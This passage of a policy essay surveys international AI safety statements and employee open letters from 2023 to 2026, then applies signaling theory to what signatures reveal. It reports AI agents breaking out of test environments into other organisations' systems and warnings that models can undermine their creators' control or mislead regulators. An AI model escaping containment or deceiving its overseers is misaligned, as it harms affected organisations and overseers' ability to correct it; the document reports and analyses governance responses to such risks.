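In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five. No AI system should:

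- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

The IDAIS signers put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with anything from experiments to mathematical proofs. They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules, with access to global markets depending on the result. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed, as did ByteDance's head of research. The Beijing red lines forbade behaviour that these companies' models were probably not yet capable of, whereas a pause would have affected the companies immediately.

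The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about what governments should do in an emergency. In a New York Times report republished by Portside, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took part, asked "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves. Gardels printed the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signers wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions. They added early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before it crossed a red line. They suggested that once a model reached such a threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a safety case before the company trained it further. They also raised the idea of giving AI engineers a personal duty to the public, like doctors have. Gardels called this the group's most substantive consensus so far, though he co-founded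 the institute that hosted the meeting.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signers warned that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. These recommendations are broader than the ones from Venice.

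The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, produced the most practical text. It focused on criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control only in a closing warning. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) includes the full statement. The signers wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write these into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. They asked developers to check the identity of users of the most dangerous models. On biology, they wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and more work on removing dangerous knowledge from the training data for open models.

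They also forecast that groups with minimal resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

### How a small group writes a detailed text

The organisers list 19 signers for Ditchley, 24 for Beijing and just over 30 each for Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, participants spent the first day on technical and policy discussions that produced the statement, and presented it to Chinese officials and company heads on the second (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024)). In London, they drafted and signed the text over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Two dozen people are unlikely to have written the Beijing statement from scratch in a day, so the organisers probably arrived with a draft.

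The invented example of experts who each have an independent one-in-ten chance of rejecting any clause shows why meeting in person helps. Only about 35% of them can sign a fixed text with ten clauses, so an organiser who emails it to twenty experts can expect seven signatures. But each clause has only two opponents on average. If all twenty meet, they can reword each clause until its opponents accept it, so that everyone can sign.

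The drafters may need a vague word to reach each of these agreements. Four of the five Beijing red lines depend on one: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". A developer and a regulator could disagree about what each of these words means. Some of them may have been in the draft from the start, since a rule against any increase in an AI system's influence would be absurd, but they still leave a lot for later negotiators to settle.

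A small meeting also starts with a narrower range of views than the field as a whole, because people who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme risks from AI are likely to take those risks seriously already. The organisers choose whom to invite, and they also sign the statement. Five of the 31 people listed for Venice worked for FAR.AI or its project the Safe AI Forum, which ran the meeting. A statement from such a group shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a text, which is useful for diplomats to know, but it doesn't show what most AI researchers think.

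The texts also have signatories and authors in common, so they do not independently confirm one another. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Hadfield signed all of the first four dialogue statements, and at least nine of the *Science* paper's 25 authors signed one or more of them. When several of these texts contain the same demand, the most likely reason is that the same people were involved.

Organisers can sometimes win broad support for detailed policies. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) after AI models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The letter recommended that developers keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default, that a new international body set standards for containing them, and that companies be required to report failures to that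 body. It acknowledged that some people blamed the models' goals for the incidents and others blamed careless security, and it asked for work on both. The recommendations would mainly restrict companies, so most university researchers could sign without giving anything up. They also concern a single problem, which left potential signatories less to object to.

### Two broader coalitions

Scientists can also attract more contributors by limiting their recommendations to research. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference on which AI safety research the world needs most. The resulting Singapore Consensus divided this research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. After a second conference in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of an update with Oskar Galeev, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.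 The update added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the update. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, officials from several governments, and a member of the campaign group ControlAI. Their recommendations are detailed. For example, they want researchers to find ways of removing dangerous knowledge from an open model, and then to test whether retraining could restore it.

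Casper and Mindermann call the result "not a policy document". They argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn helps everyone, with little or no competitive disadvantage. That explains why rival companies could take part, but it also limits what the document can achieve. On sexual abuse images of children, the contributors found that the science was comparatively mature and that the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives and accountability to use them. A list of research priorities can't settle what those incentives should be.

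*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 lists principles for keeping humans in charge of AI and shows the logos of more than 40 organisations that endorsed it. They range from the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders to Progressive Democrats of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. None of the leading AI developers is among the endorsers.

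The Singapore contributors could explain how to test a model, which few members of a teachers' union could do. But a legislator worried about the next election will probably care more about the union. Each coalition avoided the subject that would have split it. The companies in Singapore did not have to accept a new law, and the churches and unions did not have to agree on technical standards.

### What happened to the one-third target

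The demand to spend a third of AI R&D on safety appeared in four texts within seven months, then weakened.

| Text | Who should pay | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the *Science* paper, October 2023 | Companies and governments | At least a third of AI R&D funding |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Leading developers, with governments funding academic and nonprofit research | At least a third of AI R&D |
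| Beijing, March 2024 | Developers and government funders | At least a third of AI R&D budgets |
| *Science*, May 2024 | Major technology companies and public funders | At least a third of AI R&D budgets |
| Venice, September 2024 | States, companies, philanthropists and experts, through independent global funds | A third of AI R&D, "eventually" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not among the three main calls | No figure |
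| London, April 2026 | Governments and developers, for particular kinds of research and defence | No figure |

The Ditchley statement had the firmest wording on spending. Its signers asked developers for a "minimum spending commitment" on safety alone. The *Science* paper allowed the money to go to "safety and ethical use", so a company might count work on privacy or bias as part of that spending.

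In Venice the signers replaced the minimum with a target that had no date. Because the target only has to be met "eventually", a government can support it without putting anything into next year's budget. The signers did ask for more in one respect, since independent funds would control the spending instead of the companies. But they no longer asked any particular company to spend a third of its own budget.

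The figure's absence from the London statement is weaker evidence of a retreat, since the statement was about urgent attacks and not research funding in general. It was also firm on other points, such as the legal compact. Still, if the target had been gaining support, its main sponsors would probably have kept repeating it. It may have been too ambitious. Moving from 1–3% of publications to a third of spending would have meant reorganising the whole field, and nobody had agreed on what counted as safety research.

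### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 other researchers published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge.

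The authors cited figures from inside the companies. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, noted their caveats that shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion.

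GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises proposals for governments under three headings. To see how far automation has gone, governments could place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on the pace of progress and the use of AI in important research decisions. To keep control, they could set safety requirements for continued development, put a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities, and build the ability to shut down dangerous experiments. They could also develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow down before anyone needs one. To prepare society, they could write emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass unemployment or a loss of control.

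The list is long but less specific than it looks. The authors say that policymakers "should urgently prioritize" three aims, but they introduce the measures with "such as by", so a government could choose other means and still claim to have followed the advice. They propose a speed limit without giving a speed or a way to measure it, and they don't say in the summary which agency would enforce it. Bengio and his co-authors had written more firmly in *Science* that regulators "can and should require" access for auditors.

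The new paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which may have made firmer wording harder to agree on, although the subject is also newer and more uncertain. A looser proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist may matter more to a politician than a stricter one from professors.

The authors' proposal that companies report how they allocate their R&D spending is distantly related to the one-third target. It would not require anyone to spend more on safety, but a government would have needed the same information to enforce the old target.

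The authors also took a softer position on self-improvement than some of them had in Beijing. Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song of Berkeley had signed a statement there that drew a red line against any AI system that could improve itself, or create another as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance. In 2026 they asked for ways to monitor self-improvement and to slow or stop it if necessary. It is hard to say whether Anthropic had already crossed the Beijing line when its systems were doing a quarter of the R&D work under light supervision. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for the forum that ran the Beijing meeting, had pointed out that the criteria for meaningful human approval remained unclear.

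Auditors inside the companies would face a similar problem. Song, who is also a vice president at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*). A government that follows the paper's first recommendation would have to decide how much of the auditors' work to leave to AI.

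## What do AI company employees ask for in their own letters?

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark published their warning about an intelligence explosion together with professors. Employees of AI companies have also written letters that hardly anyone else could sign. Because the signatories come from one industry, these letters show little about how widely society shares their worries. But employees can describe what they have seen at work, and their employers have the power to grant some of their requests.

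### A Right to Warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names.

They argued that as long as governments did not oversee these companies effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signers had in mind were perfectly legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

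- to make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and to take away nobody's vested pay for such criticism
- to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can speak publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

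The last principle is the most demanding for a company, which would lose some control over its secrets. The signers softened it by accepting that employees should try the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

These demands are substantive, and an outsider with access to a company's contracts could check whether it meets most of them. The signers could testify that the agreements existed and kept people quiet, which a professor signing the same text could not have done. Their evidence would have been just as good if three people had signed instead of thirteen.

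OpenAI had partly conceded the first principle before the letter came out. In May 2024, after Vox reported that departing staff could lose their vested shares for refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce those promises. The company pointed to its anonymous hotline when the letter appeared and published a policy on raising concerns later that year, but neither would have protected someone who took confidential information to a newspaper.

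Lawmakers moved more slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and that September California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel inside the company. It protects only staff whose jobs involve managing such dangers, and it does not protect people who go public. The law therefore adopts much of the second principle but little of the fourth.

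### Support for one California bill

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test for severe dangers and take reasonable care to prevent them, and it included protections for whistleblowers.

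The AI company employees who endorsed SB 1047 did so when it was already on Governor Newsom's desk, so their demand was about as specific as a demand can be. Nobody could still change the text, so anyone who wanted AI regulation but disliked a clause had to refuse to sign or set the objection aside. Many of the signers were also contradicting their employers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. As people who did the work, the employees could give Newsom an assurance he could not easily get elsewhere, that companies could feasibly test their models for severe harms and install safeguards.

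Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings. The employees could tell him that the tests were practical, but their expertise didn't settle either objection, because both were about which models the state should regulate. He asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure.

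### Google and OpenAI staff on military AI

Employees addressed their own managers again in February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting those limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number had grown to nearly a thousand when TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. By then the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

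Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own bosses to refuse two specific uses of AI. It also mattered that staff of both companies signed the same letter. If each company's managers feared that the other would take the contract, a letter from Google employees alone would have given Google a reason to refuse but no reason to think OpenAI would refuse too.

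### The request in *Pacing the Frontier*

Five months later, AI company employees turned instead to the government to address the problem of competition. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signers (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A day later it had 1,224 (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government, in 27 words, to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The letter says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", a claim that insiders are well placed to make. It warns of a real risk that AI would then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. It says society might need "the option to buy time", but that no company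 or country could easily slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

This is a cautious, procedural demand. The signers did not describe the tools, set a deadline or ask the US government to lead the effort. They did ask it to do something their employers could not do on their own. One signer from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, said this made the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable".

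Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of the launch. He counted names by searching the letter's website and took employee counts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |
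| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | about 26,300 |

These shares are a poor measure of how many employees agreed. The totals include people in sales and accounting whom the organisers may never have approached, and Trask's count covers only people who signed within a day. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, far more than 4% of whom had signed. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, which may have encouraged their staff to do so. Mowshowitz noticed that employees of SpaceX, which owns xAI, were conspicuously absent.

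OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said the letter was consistent with its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also raised the need for pacing with White House officials.

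The number of signatures grew from about 100 in 2024 to more than 1,100 in 2026, probably in part because of company support. Many employees signed in 2024 against their companies' wishes, whereas one company helped write the 2026 letter and two publicly supported it. The news probably contributed too, since OpenAI had disclosed a week before the 2026 letter that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter's mild wording therefore doesn't account for all of the growth.

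### How the drafters chose their words

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Mowshowitz admired the wording and identified several deliberate choices in it.

The drafters wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". Because a pace can be fast or slow, people who disagree about stopping can all want to control it. Two OpenAI employees with different views on stopping both signed. Viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised followers to fight against a permanent pause. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

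Dario Amodei's later essays suggest that the word mattered to him too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two would be very useful. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

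The signers also asked only for the ability to slow AI down, and left open whether anyone should use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option. Dean Ball, who had dismissed the superintelligence statement nine months earlier, signed this letter as an OpenAI employee. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. People with very different forecasts could accept this request, as they could the scientists' if-then rules.

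The drafters wrote about systems beyond "our ability to understand or control", but did not say what such systems might do. Like the organisers of the red lines call before them, they did not mention extinction.

Finally, they introduced the request with "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The Trump administration had spent the previous two months deciding which advanced models companies could release. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another. Mowshowitz read the phrase as a pitch to the White House, which could support the request as an extension of its own policy without admitting any neglect.

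Mowshowitz complained that many opponents began by ignoring these distinctions. Even a sympathetic reader of the headlines would have missed some of them, since Axios wrote of momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism" and Fortune of "an AI slowdown plan".

### Did the signers understate the danger?

Nate Soares, who had urged people to speak about the danger without embarrassment, went through the letter clause by clause. He thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. Mowshowitz replied to most of his points.

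| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future "is not guaranteed" | If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it | Agreed that this was the softest sentence |
| "To realize AI's potential" | Treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh a reading, though he would have preferred "potential upside" |
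| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of models that hack other companies, while signers may mean the end of humanity | Ambiguous on purpose, and rightly so |
| "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Futile once AI systems rapidly improve themselves | Necessary, even if they are not enough |
| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that the companies have the problem under control | A way to interest the White House |
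| "pace" | A weasel word | A very strong choice |

Soares praised the passage about AI research accelerating beyond human control, and the clear request for help. He was glad the statement existed and assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over it. But he found it "a far cry from real candor" compared with what people expect from engineers whose work puts lives at risk.

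Mowshowitz mostly shared Soares's view of the danger but disagreed about what a letter can achieve. He placed this one on the "Pareto frontier" between what it said and who would sign, meaning that the drafters could not have strengthened it without losing signatories, or gained signatories without weakening it. Nobody outside the drafting group can check this, because it has not published the versions it rejected.

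Soares suggested writing that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may need" already protects signers from committing themselves, so the rest of the sentence can be bold. Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version but believed that the word "stop" would have lost many signers. Perhaps the drafters could have gone a little further than he supposed, at least with Amodei. Amodei considers stopping infeasible, but in the same passage of his second essay he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he could perhaps have accepted a sentence that asks only for the option.

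The ambiguity of "emerging risks" may be a more serious problem. A legislator who thinks of hacked companies will support better computer security, and may believe she has given the signers what they wanted.

### What the signers left out

Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, pointed out that the signers did not specify what form any intervention should take or give evidence about the danger or the speed of AI progress that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz, who reported these points, agreed but thought that putting either into the letter would have been a serious mistake. Fist suggested that the government begin by hiring experts, requiring transparency, monitoring the companies and enforcing export controls on chips. Mowshowitz supported all of this but warned against doing only this, because diplomacy takes time.

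A week after the launch, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed a tentative list of measures for the United States. It defined "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence in a country or worldwide. The signers had asked for an international effort, but the paper suggested that it might be best to begin with domestic rules. It argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

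Amodei's definition is looser. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. A company could meet this definition by testing each model more thoroughly, but Lifland and colleagues would want to know whether the next model had arrived later.

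### Can employees move a government?

A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. His example was the November 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff calling for Altman's return after the board dismissed him. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* could not threaten the White House in this way. The reader doubted that they would change the mind of an administration reluctant to cede important decisions to international bodies. He recalled that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence, even though they had built the bomb.

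Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful. He wrote that officials know they can't judge which AI problems are important, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Both readers could be right if a letter helps officials who are already willing to act but doesn't influence the rest.

Employees also have to persuade officials that they are sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the letter, answered critics who suspected the signers of advertising their products or wanting rules that would keep out competitors. He knew some of the other signers and believed they were sincere. That is decent evidence about the signers he knew, but it does not rule out commercial motives at the companies that endorsed the letter.

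O'Callahan answered people who think China would cheat by pointing out that the leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so everyone would notice if they stopped publishing them. He concluded that Americans can trust China more easily than China can trust them. But a Chinese company could keep its best model secret and go on publishing weaker ones, so verification, which he also wanted, would still be necessary.

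### What the companies and Washington had done by December 2026

The companies were the first to act. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. In his first essay, published that month, Amodei borrowed the letter's name, linked to the letter, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

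This fits the view that employees influence their employers more than they influence governments, but the letter may have had little to do with Amodei's change of mind. He attributed it to the recent acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He had also signed the letter himself, so his staff are unlikely to have needed it to convince him.

Washington responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump brought technology executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while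 Amodei called the accord "a start". It may improve safety inside the six companies, but it is not international and does not commit them to build any means of slowing the whole field.

The international part of the request has made less progress. In mid-September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the subject at their AI dialogue that month. Amodei later applauded the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Two governments can use a hotline to report accidents to each other, but they would need much more to check that neither was secretly racing ahead.

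On 30 November, Amodei expanded the letter's short request into something close to a detailed programme in his second essay. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and rules to pace frontier development as a whole. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, explained that an agency could block the training of a model as well as its release. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but now preferred to hold back any model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. The other signers had not endorsed these proposals by signing the letter in July.

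Anthropic also announced its own 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and now thought 85 would have been fairer. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, as he supposed they might, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days per generation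 would add about 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI published an essay hours after Amodei's. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh observed that they did not specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement. Both companies had endorsed the same request in July, but four months later only Anthropic was asking for a law.

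Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected that Amodei said little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic rules alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

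In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and according to Parekh, Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need Trump's signature.

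## What does a signature reveal about the person who signs?

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but by December only Anthropic was asking for a law. A legislator who read the two endorsements in July could not have known which company would go further. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly outside politics, and their models help explain when she can learn something about a signer from a signature.

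### Signals that cost some people more than others

Employers can't see how capable applicants are before hiring them, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be capable. Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that education can help employers tell more capable applicants from less capable ones, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it costs the more capable ones less. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones half as much.

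Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after paying for the education, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker would be left with 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer therefore guesses correctly which workers are more productive. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the employer requires less than 1, everyone gets the education, and if the employer requires more than 2, nobody does.

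A signal is informative only if it costs more for people who lack the quality in question, so a high cost alone is not enough. Spence counted time and psychological discomfort as costs, which matters for open letters because hardly anyone pays money to sign one. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense would be more embarrassed to see her name under a statement about it than a worried colleague would be.

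Spence also noted that a characteristic can be a useful signal for one kind of job but not for another. Similarly, a chief executive's signature on the one-sentence statement of 2023 was better evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously than that he would accept regulation.

### Why free messages can still inform

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself make the sender worse off, whether or not the message is true. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) begins its review of cheap talk with a case in which nobody should believe the speaker. A speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth is will always say whatever produces that response, so a rational listener ignores him.

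The result changes when the speaker and the listener share some interests. In Crawford and Sobel's model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), the speaker then divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Communication in the model is more informative when the two want more similar things.

Suppose the danger from a company's next model lies between 0 and 10, every value is equally likely, and only the company knows it. A legislature wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, since its staff would die in a catastrophe too, but it always wants them one point laxer than the legislature does. If the legislature believed exact figures from the company, the company would report a danger of 6 as 5, so the legislature can't trust them.

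The company can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 7. If it says "above", the legislature expects a danger of 8.5 and sets its rules there. If it says "below", the legislature sets them at 3.5. When the danger is exactly 7, the company wants rules of 6, which is 2.5 points from either. It prefers 8.5 when the danger is higher and 3.5 when the danger is lower, so it never gains by lying. If it wanted rules at least 2.5 points laxer than the legislature wants, the legislature could learn nothing from what it says.

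A company leader who says in one vague sentence that AI could cause extinction sends a rough message of this kind. How strongly that message counts as evidence of danger depends on what else he wants. Some critics of the 2023 statement thought company leaders liked to make their technology sound powerful. If the company in the example wanted the legislature to react one point too strongly, the dividing line would fall from 7 to 3, and "above" would be much weaker evidence of danger. Two people who disagree about a chief executive's motives can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same signature.

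### How far a signature should move an observer

Suppose 300 of 1,000 company leaders would accept binding rules. An observer who knows nothing else about a leader would estimate a 30% chance that he is one of the 300. The organisers of a statement can offer all 1,000 either a vague text or a specific one.

| | Vague text | Specific text |
|---|---|---|
| Signers among the 300 who would accept rules | 270 (90%) | 150 (50%) |
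| Signers among the 700 who would not | 560 (80%) | 35 (5%) |
| Chance that a signer would accept rules | 33% | 81% |
| Chance that someone who refused to sign would accept rules | 18% | 18% |

(All figures are invented.)

The vague text gets 830 signatures, but each one barely changes the observer's estimate of whether the signer would accept rules, because leaders who would are only slightly more likely to sign than those who wouldn't. Leaders who would accept rules are ten times as likely as the others to sign the specific text. But that text gets less than a quarter as many signatures, and half of the leaders who agree with the organisers don't sign it.

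The last row follows from a rule that Little proves for rational observers. Their estimates must average out to their original estimate, so if they think more of people who sign, they must think less of people who refuse. In this example, refusing the vague text is as damaging as refusing the specific one because so few leaders refuse it. Meta's leaders did not sign in 2023, and observers could learn something from that if someone had asked those leaders to sign.

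The vague text may be much better evidence of what a leader believes. If half of all leaders feared extinction, and 95% of them signed, along with 20% of the rest, a signature would raise the chance that a leader feared extinction from 50% to 83%. Observers don't know these percentages. People who dismiss the 2023 signatures as empty talk and people who take them seriously are, in effect, guessing different values for the share of leaders who would sign without fearing extinction.

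### What politicians can learn from the number of names

A busy politician is more likely to notice how many people signed than to study each signer. In Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), people protest even though it is a burden and each could leave it to others, and a political leader learns from the turnout. But some people with extreme views protest and some apathetic people stay home regardless of what they know, so the leader can't learn what either group has found out.

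A reader should compare the number of signatures with the number she expected. If she thinks 300 committed campaigners would sign any letter about the dangers of AI, she learns about the opinions of only 50 others from a letter with 350 names. An unexpected signature is more informative. Dean Ball had called the superintelligence statement silly, so she could learn more from his signature on the July 2026 letter than from another by Yoshua Bengio.

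The number of signers also matters less when they all know the same things. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) assumes that useful information is scattered among citizens, who can pass it on by signing petitions. That assumption fits employees who work with different unreleased models better than it fits members of the public who have read the same articles. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann, 1994) found that when people act before a vote to show what they know, they can add enough noise to make the vote's result worse.

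### What signing costs professors, staff and chief executives

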